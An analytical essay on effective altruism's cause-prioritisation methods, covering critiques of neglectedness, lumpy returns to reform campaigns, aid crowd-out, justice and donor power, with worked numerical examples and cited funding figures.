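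Neglectedness has drawn the most criticism of the three factors. In March 2025, Trevor Levin wrote in *tlevin's quick takes* that the concept "has been a disaster for EA", though he admitted he was exaggerating. He argued that past spending is only a clue to how much good the next dollar will do, and a poor one if much of the money was badly spent. The world spends over $2 trillion a year on scientific research, yet Levin noted that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) found and supported work on designing proteins by computer that later won a Nobel Prize.

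Linda Linsefors drew a similar conclusion in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (2023), where she suggested counting the money spent on each solution instead of each problem. Governments and charities spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year trying to prevent nuclear war, but only a small fraction of that on ways to feed people afterwards, when smoke might block the sun.

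Her other example shows how hard that is. She thought that few organisations were protecting rainforests to slow climate change, but a commenter replied that this is among the best-funded causes in climate philanthropy. Another commenter, who worked in biotechnology, warned that a solution can look neglected only because of how someone describes it. His prospective employer makes sensors from an unusual kind of molecule. Almost no other companies use that molecule, but a great many make products that do the same job.

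Neglect can also make the first dollars spent on a problem do less good than later ones. In *A cause can be too neglected*, Saulius Šimčikas (2020) described looking into the welfare of baitfish, which anglers use as live bait, and of rodents fed to pet snakes. Apparently nobody was working on either, which he had counted as an advantage until he considered what starting would involve. Somebody has to do the basic research, set up an organisation staffed by beginners, and persuade supporters to care about something they have never heard of. By contrast, a donor to suicide hotlines can fund people who already know how to run them.

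Suppose a new baitfish charity must spend $400,000 on research, hiring and training before it helps any fish, and can then help one for every $2. An established charity helps a similar animal for $4.

| Total given to the new charity | Animals helped | Average cost per animal |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 0 | – |
| $500,000 | 50,000 | $10 |
| $800,000 | 200,000 | $4 |
| $2 million | 800,000 | $2.50 |

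A donor who gives the first $100,000 achieves nothing if no one else ever contributes. If others have already paid the starting costs, the same gift helps 50,000 animals, twice as many as it would at the established charity. If five donors with $400,000 each choose five different neglected causes with costs like these, they help no animals, though they could help 800,000 by all funding the same one. One of Šimčikas's readers therefore suggested measuring neglectedness for an investment of a stated size, not for a single extra dollar.

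Šimčikas thought this was only a minor argument against new causes, because the first people to try one also find out whether it is promising. Some skills also carry over. However, he doubted that putting pressure on companies, which has worked well for hens, would work on baitfish sellers, because their customers are unlikely to care.

Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* reports that the first dollars into a neglected field can go especially far. Its main example is lead poisoning, which kills more than 1.5 million people a year but received only $10–15 million a year from philanthropists before 2024. Malaria and tuberculosis, with similar burdens, received about 100 times as much. But others had already paid much of the cost of starting work on lead. Researchers had found it in Bangladeshi turmeric, the authorities had acted, and a later study found that lead in people's blood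 had fallen by about 30 per cent. A donor could therefore pay to repeat something that had worked, whereas the baitfish donor would have to pay to discover what works, and there may be nobody to give the money to. Coefficient Giving delays entering some fields until it finds the right person to lead the work.

### Why has nobody solved it?

Low spending on a problem is evidence of low tractability, because other funders also look for problems they can solve. But people who multiply guesses for scale, neglectedness and tractability usually treat them as unrelated.

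Suppose funders have examined 100 equally large problems, of which 50 are good and 50 are nearly hopeless. Doubling the money spent on a problem would solve 10 per cent of it if it is good and 0.1 per cent if it is nearly hopeless. The funders judge fairly well, so they put serious money into 40 of the good problems and five of the hopeless ones. That leaves 55 neglected problems, of which ten are good. Doubling the money for a neglected problem would solve 1.9 per cent of it on average, compared with 8.9 per cent for a well-funded one.

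An evaluator who can't tell the two kinds apart might use the overall average of 5 per cent for all of them. If the neglected problems receive a tenth as much money, she will conclude that a dollar does ten times as much good there, when on average it does only about twice as much.

The correction depends on why funders stayed away. If they ignored a problem because they didn't care about the victims, their absence is no evidence about whether it can be solved. 80,000 Hours therefore counts neglect as a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for it, which it thinks is common. It also suggests that someone who cares about a group ten times as much as most people do can expect to do about ten times as much good, by her own standards, if she helps that group. Others will have stopped giving once the next dollar seemed no better than a dollar spent elsewhere, and she values what that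 dollar buys ten times as highly as they do.

The reason for neglect can also show what kind of work is missing. *Neglectedness is not enough* makes this point about any problem chosen because others ignore it. If people neglect hens because hens can't vote or buy things, the hens need advocates. But a campaign to raise awareness of ageing will achieve little if people neglect it because biologists don't know where to begin.

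### What the framework is still for

80,000 Hours defends the three factors mainly by arguing that direct estimates are often impossible. Nobody knows how long a discovery will take, the circumstances of a political campaign keep changing, and in some fields no one has studied any intervention. Few people could say what another $1 million of research into ageing would achieve, but people can find out that ageing contributes to almost two thirds of the world's ill health and that only a tiny number of institutes study its causes directly. They still have to guess how much of the problem more research would solve, but two people who disagree about ageing can see that they disagree about the biology rather than the size of the problem.

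Broad problems also suit people who are planning careers. A student can aim to work on global health for 20 years, but the best intervention in the field will probably change several times before she retires. A commenter from 80,000 Hours made this point in reply to Linsefors, adding that a problem is just a cluster of solutions that call for similar knowledge and contacts. People can define a problem as broadly as international development or as narrowly as the bednets in one village, depending on what they are planning.

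Choosing the problem first would waste effort if solutions to the same problem differed more than problems do. 80,000 Hours estimates that moving from social problems in rich countries to global poverty multiplies a person's impact by about 20, and that choosing the best health programmes multiplies it by perhaps another five, which supports starting with the problem. But 80,000 Hours also cites data in which the best health programmes were ten times as cost-effective as the mean and 60 times as cost-effective as the median, so the median programme was a sixth as cost-effective as the mean. If the factor of 20 holds for the mean programme, someone who moves to global health and picks a median one multiplies their impact by about three.

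*Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability*, a 2025 introduction, calls the framework an equation but says that "very few people actually try to solve" it. Coefficient Giving describes the three criteria as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness. Since 2012 it has used them to sort through hundreds of possible causes, from traffic safety to geomagnetic storms. Staff begin by reading and interviewing experts, and write a full review of the evidence only if a cause looks promising.

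Within its global health and wellbeing work, Coefficient Giving then estimates the cost-effectiveness of grants directly and usually funds only those that should buy a year of healthy life for $50 or less. It applies the same limit to every cause there, so it can move money from a field with too few good grants to one with more than its budget covers, until the last dollar does about as much good in both. A fixed ranking of problems isn't enough to guide these decisions, because the best grant in a lower-ranked field may be better than the tenth best in a higher-ranked one.

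Research has moved the same way. Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues reported in *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?* (November 2025) that the vast majority of research on priorities now compares interventions within a cause. That should improve individual grants, but it makes Plant's worry about rejected problems more serious, because fewer people are checking whether the original choice of causes was right.

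I think Plant's order is best for a donor, with one addition. She can use size and current spending to quickly narrow hundreds of problems to a dozen, provided she asks why each one is neglected. She should then sketch the best solution she can find to each, and make detailed estimates only for the few where evidence exists. She should also revisit some of the rejected problems every few years. Someone choosing a career can stop earlier, because she will have time to find the best solutions once she is working in the field.

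Neither scores nor direct estimates settle the hardest choices. According to 80,000 Hours, one campaign spent about $85 million over ten years persuading companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and has so far spared around a billion birds from cages, at less than nine cents a hen. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, which would spare roughly 47,000 hens. A donor could score factory farming and malaria instead, or make either estimate much more precise, and she would still have to decide how many hens' lives outside a cage matter as much as a child's life.

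## Do these methods neglect political and institutional change?

Effective altruists are better known for handing out bednets than for changing the laws, customs and governments that keep people poor. Critics have complained about this since the movement's early years, but for different reasons, so a good answer to one complaint may not answer the others. Some think that cost-effectiveness estimates undervalue reform because its results are hard to count. Others think that private aid makes poor countries' governments worse, that effective altruism has no place for justice, or that rich donors have no right to so much influence.

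### Campaigns that achieve nothing until they win

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, give the most exact version of the complaint about measurement. They are broadly sympathetic to the movement, but they think charity evaluators look at what past donations achieved and assume the next dollar will do about the same, a habit they call "myopic marginalism". This assumption works for bednets, because the next net protects a child about as well as the last one did, but it fails when benefits come in large jumps instead of rising steadily with each dollar.

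Their main example is oppressive customs. Female genital mutilation persists in some communities because men there refuse to marry women who haven't undergone it. Everyone would be better off if all families stopped, but a family that stops alone ruins its daughter's chances of marriage. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up.

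Suppose 10,000 families follow a custom of this kind, which does 30 units of harm to a girl. If her family refuses while everyone else conforms, she avoids that harm but suffers 50 units from losing her marriage prospects. That loss shrinks as more families refuse. It is 35 units when 30 per cent have refused, so refusing is still worse than conforming. At 40 per cent it falls to 30 units, which equals the harm of the custom, and after that the remaining families all have a reason to stop. If a charity can persuade one family for every $500, it can end the custom by persuading 4,000 families, for about $2 million.

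| Spent so far | Families persuaded | Girls better off | What the next $500,000 would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 1,000 | 0 | Nothing |
| $1 million | 2,000 | 0 | Nothing |
| $1.5 million | 3,000 | 0 | End the custom for 10,000 girls |
| $2 million | 4,000, and then the rest follow | 10,000 | Nothing |

An evaluator who judges by past results would reject the charity at $1.5 million, just before it succeeds, and recommend it at $2 million, after its work is done. Over the whole campaign, the cost is $200 per girl.

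Now suppose four donors each give $500,000. As with the people who get a bednet to a child, each can claim the whole result. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the credit by averaging what each donor adds across every possible order of arrival. Each donor comes last, and so makes the difference, in a quarter of the orders, which gives her credit for 2,500 girls. This figure is useful for four people deciding whether to start a campaign together. But if three of them have already paid, the fourth should count all 10,000 girls, because the whole result depends on her donation.

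Côté and Steuwer think donors can rarely make this calculation because nobody knows the tipping point in advance. Only China practised footbinding, so reformers had no earlier case to learn from. A campaign in Eritrea may also be a poor guide to one in Afghanistan.

When nobody knows how much money the campaign needs, each gift has some chance of tipping it, so the expected benefit is spread across gifts, as it is for research problems of unknown difficulty. Suppose an evaluator thinks the campaign might need any multiple of $500,000 up to $5 million, all equally likely. The first $500,000 has a 10 per cent chance of ending the custom, so it frees an expected 1,000 girls at $500 each. If the charity has spent $1.5 million without success, seven possibilities remain. The next $500,000 then has a one-in-seven chance of success, or about $350 a girl. Failure so far raises the expected value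 of the next gift, unless it also suggests that the campaign can never work.

Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, accepts that the expected returns to a campaign with lumpy benefits may still diminish in the usual way. Lumpy benefits are therefore a serious problem when extrapolating from past results, but a much smaller one when estimating the chance of winning. Those estimates, however, often rest on very little evidence.

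Broi worries more about effective altruists' tendency to assume diminishing returns and advise people to take the easiest opportunities first. Two donors might each choose between an ordinary charity and a reform that needs them both. If both choose the charity, they do 1 unit of good in total. If only one does, she achieves 0.6 and the other achieves nothing. If both back the reform, they achieve 2. A donor who looks only for the best use of her own money will choose the charity, and one who spends each year's budget on the best option available that year will never save enough for anything larger. Effective altruists often talk to one another, so they could agree to pool their money. But somebody has to propose the reform first, and people who expect the best opportunities to be small and cheap may not look for it.

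### Does private aid weaken governments?

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan was among several scholars who made a more political complaint in 2015. She wrote that effective altruists tacitly assume that "the individual, not the community, class or state" is what moral theory is about. In the critics' view, private aid treats the symptoms of poverty but not its causes. The philosopher Jeff McMahan answered that he is neither a community nor a state, and can decide only what he will do. That is true, but he can decide to join a political party or a union.

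The political scientist Emily Clough and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Angus Deaton argued that aid can worsen the causes of poverty. When charities provide services that a government could provide, the government can cut back its own effort or never learn to provide them, so the short-term gain disappears and the state ends up weaker. Deaton has also argued that aid can prop up violent regimes, since relief in a war zone reaches hungry people only if the local warlord allows it.

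A charity could reduce the pressure on officials to maintain public services. For example, a public clinic might serve 100 families, ten of whom complain to the district whenever medicines run out. A charity opens a better clinic nearby, and 30 families move to it, including eight of the ten who complain. Only two of the remaining 70 families still complain, so officials can let the public clinic decline with little opposition.

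The evidence on whether aid weakens political institutions is mixed, and much of it concerns money from foreign governments. *The Curse of Aid* (Djankov, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2008) compared 108 countries between 1960 and 1999 and found that large amounts of aid damaged democratic institutions. *Does Foreign Aid Harm Political Institutions?* (Jones and Tarp, 2016) found a small positive effect, mainly from steady aid intended to improve governance. Donors tend to choose countries that are already in trouble or already reforming, so these comparisons can't easily separate the effects of aid from the conditions that attract it.

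*Aid Crowd-Out* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2020) examines a case in Ugandan villages that is closer to what effective altruists fund. When a health charity arrived in a village that already had a government health worker, it tended to draw that worker away, and care got worse. The charity improved care in villages that had no such worker. This suggests that the harm is real but that donors can often foresee it by asking who already does the work.

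The aid cuts of 2025 are another rough test. If aid mostly replaces what governments would otherwise do, governments should have taken over when it stopped. Yet GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports roughly $50 million in grants in the first half of 2026 to fill gaps left by the cuts in family planning, HIV treatment and malaria prevention. GiveWell searches for gaps, so it would be less likely to notice places where a government had stepped in. A state that has relied on donors for decades also can't build a health service in a year, so the critics may still be right about the long run. But a donor who withheld bednets to make a government more accountable would be trading children's lives now for an effect that nobody has shown.

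GiveWell's deduction for effects on other funders wouldn't capture a slow loss of pressure on officials. Côté and Steuwer point out that this is less of a problem for campaigns, because a charity that argues against child marriage isn't doing a job the government would otherwise do, and may help officials who want the same thing.

### Does the outlook leave out justice?

Crary (2021) argues in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* that better estimates wouldn't help, because effective altruism's outlook is itself wrong. She argues that the movement has succeeded mainly because it fits comfortably with the political and economic institutions behind some of the harms it tries to relieve. She accepts that many members are sincere but calls the movement "a straightforward example of moral corruption". In her view, talk of doing the "most good" is confused, and ranking outcomes leaves out justice and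 what people can achieve only by acting together.

The argument from success is weak, because an idea can be popular with bankers and still be right, and most hospitals and universities fit just as comfortably into the same institutions. The point about justice is better. Côté and Steuwer, who don't share Crary's hostility, distinguish a misfortune from a crime. Malaria is a misfortune, while forced marriage is a crime that people commit against girls, taking away their freedom as well as their health. A donor might reasonably care about that difference.

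Suppose preventing a year of suffering costs $100 through malaria work and $200 through a campaign against forced marriage. A donor who counts only suffering should fund the malaria work, but one who thinks the injustice of forced marriage makes a year of suffering more than twice as important should fund the campaign. Effective altruists can give injustice this extra weight, because MacAskill treats the focus on wellbeing only as a working assumption. Crary would presumably object that this turns justice into one more quantity. But a donor with $1,000 still has to choose between the two, and refusing to compare them doesn't help her choose.

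In practice effective altruists seldom use such weights, and their caution leads them to favour health even more. Côté and Steuwer accept that a donor may prefer a programme because its effects are better known, but they deny that she must. If thousands of donors make the safe choice with every gift, and that choice is always medicine or cash, programmes that promote freedom get almost no money, although no donor intended that result.

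### Who gave donors this power?

Crary also writes that after effective altruists brought large sums to animal advocacy, the groups that rate charities became "king-makers". Organisations with poor ratings lost funding, and others felt pressure to change their missions to suit the measures. The raters have this power over people who never chose them, even when their ratings are accurate.

Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, accuses Silicon Valley's elite of embracing the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted. Such motives are hard to establish, but the scale of the money is a problem either way. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that a further $40 billion a year for Coefficient Giving depended on two companies' stock market listings. That is about 40 times what it directed in 2025.

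In November the socialist magazine Jacobin accused effective altruists of spending the money on themselves. *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) says that Coefficient Giving gave roughly $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million (58 per cent) went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million (18 per cent) went to global health and development. The article also says that much of the AI money pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships within a small community.

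Jacobin's total is too low. It relied on a public database of grants, whereas Coefficient Giving says it directed over $1 billion in 2025. A reader of Jacco's EA Forum figures on the movement's funding thought that the funder's published records might be missing up to half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Jacobin's proportions are more accurate. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) puts the grants for people and farm animals at over $400 million, which leaves roughly 60 per cent for catastrophic risks.

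The word "increasingly" is harder to defend. In July 2026, four months before the article appeared, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, more than six times what Jacobin says Coefficient Giving spent on global health and development in 2025. Coefficient Giving called this a "one-off surge", so the balance of its spending may well shift back.

Jacobin also argues that AI safety is no longer neglected, since Anthropic is worth about $1.5 trillion. But a company's value reflects what investors expect it to earn, not what anyone spends on making AI safe.

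Whether the charge of self-funding is fair depends on what the grants buy. Malaria grants also pay people who work on malaria, and nobody calls that self-dealing. But a training programme is harder to judge than a bednet charity, because it mostly counts its graduates instead of nets and deaths. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers with Coefficient Giving's support, reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni now work full-time in the field. This shows that MATS supplies the field with staff, but not that their work reduces the danger. The people who judge such work often know those who do it. For example, Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, discloses in his annual letter that his wife works at MATS. Disclosing such ties helps, but using reviewers from outside the movement would help more.

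Some critics want effective altruists to do more in politics, while others want rich donors to have less power, and these demands are nearly opposite. When Coefficient Giving pays for a housing campaign, it responds to the complaint about ignoring institutions but also gives a private funder more influence over a state's laws. It has now hired its first managing director of public policy. Elected legislators still had to vote for California's SB 79, and opponents could lobby too, so the money helped the bill get considered but could not pass it. There is no such check when a funder decides which advocacy groups survive.

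### Berkey's reply and the record

Brian Berkey answers all these critics by separating the movement's principles from its current choices. In *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2017), he argues that nothing in those principles rules out institutional reform. If a campaign would do more good than bednets, the principles require effective altruists to support it. If it would do less, he says, the critic has to explain why people should choose it anyway and leave others to die. Berkey told Knowledge at Wharton that a doctor should still treat a wounded soldier, not just protest against the war.

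The movement also spends a lot on changing laws and customs. Its best-known efforts are its housing campaigns and its work to reduce lead exposure. Coefficient Giving launched a fund for the lead work in 2024 that raised over $100 million.

| Reform | Reported result in 2025 | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Housing in Washington State | Two laws that allow denser building near public transport and relax parking rules | The laws are too new to have produced many homes |
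| Air pollution in Ghana | A law that prepares for monitoring and enforcement standards, after small grants for air monitors | The standards still have to clean the air |
| Chicken welfare in France and Germany | Promises from a large producer and a large retailer | The companies have until 2028 and 2030 to keep them |

The French campaigners estimate that the producer's promise alone will cover up to 400 million chickens a year. Coefficient Giving sensibly estimates fewer, about 165 million for both companies together.

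Defenders of effective altruism sometimes give it too much credit for political change. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, credits the movement with helping to ban pesticides often used in suicides, and adds that bans in Sri Lanka cut suicides by about 70 per cent. GiveWell has funded a group that campaigns for such bans. But Sri Lanka began restricting these pesticides decades before effective altruism existed, so its experience isn't evidence that effective altruists achieved the reform, though it is strong evidence that such a reform can save lives cheaply.

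### Do the methods ever choose reform?

Berkey's defense of the principles is correct, but Broi asks whether effective altruists' methods would find a large reform if it were the best use of the money.

GiveWell's methods mostly neglect political and institutional change. GiveWell requires strong evidence of a kind that a campaign to change a law can rarely produce, so all four programmes on its list of top charities give people goods or money directly. Coefficient Giving's methods neglect such change less. Its staff estimate the chance that each step of a plan succeeds, as they did for the lead scanner, so a campaign can score well before it has any results.

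Even so, Berger concedes part of the criticism in his letter. He writes that Coefficient Giving has worked in a "marginalist" way and that "many of our best grants have been deeply inframarginal". He means that those grants did far more good than Coefficient Giving's usual standard requires, but were possible only after staff had recruited a founder or more or less created an organisation. Someone comparing existing proposals would never have seen them. He now wants staff to take charge of whole problems, although he warns against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees as subcontractors.

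The reforms that effective altruists do choose, such as changes to paint standards, parking rules and hens' cages, are specific, have identifiable decision-makers and can plausibly be won on a modest budget. Broi's examples of what the methods might miss are much larger, such as replacing capitalism or ending all use of animals. He doesn't claim that any of these would do the most good, only that people who assume diminishing returns will struggle to evaluate them fairly. He adds that small improvements can make a larger change harder if they remove the anger that would have driven it.

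Effective altruists may be right to pass over such causes, since mass movements often fail and take up a great deal of people's time. But they should make at least a rough estimate before rejecting them, and they can do this with a break-even calculation, without knowing the tipping point. Suppose the $2 million for the campaign against the custom could instead protect 2,000 girls directly. The campaign would free 10,000 if it won, so it is the better choice if its chance of winning is above 20 per cent. People who disagree about the campaign can then debate whether its chance is that high.

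Judging whether 20 per cent is realistic requires knowing how often similar campaigns fail. Coefficient Giving's list for 2025 covers what its grantees accomplished, so it leaves out the money that achieved nothing. If ten campaigns cost $2 million each and only one succeeds, freeing 10,000 girls, the cost is $2,000 per girl, ten times the $200 calculated from the successful campaign alone.
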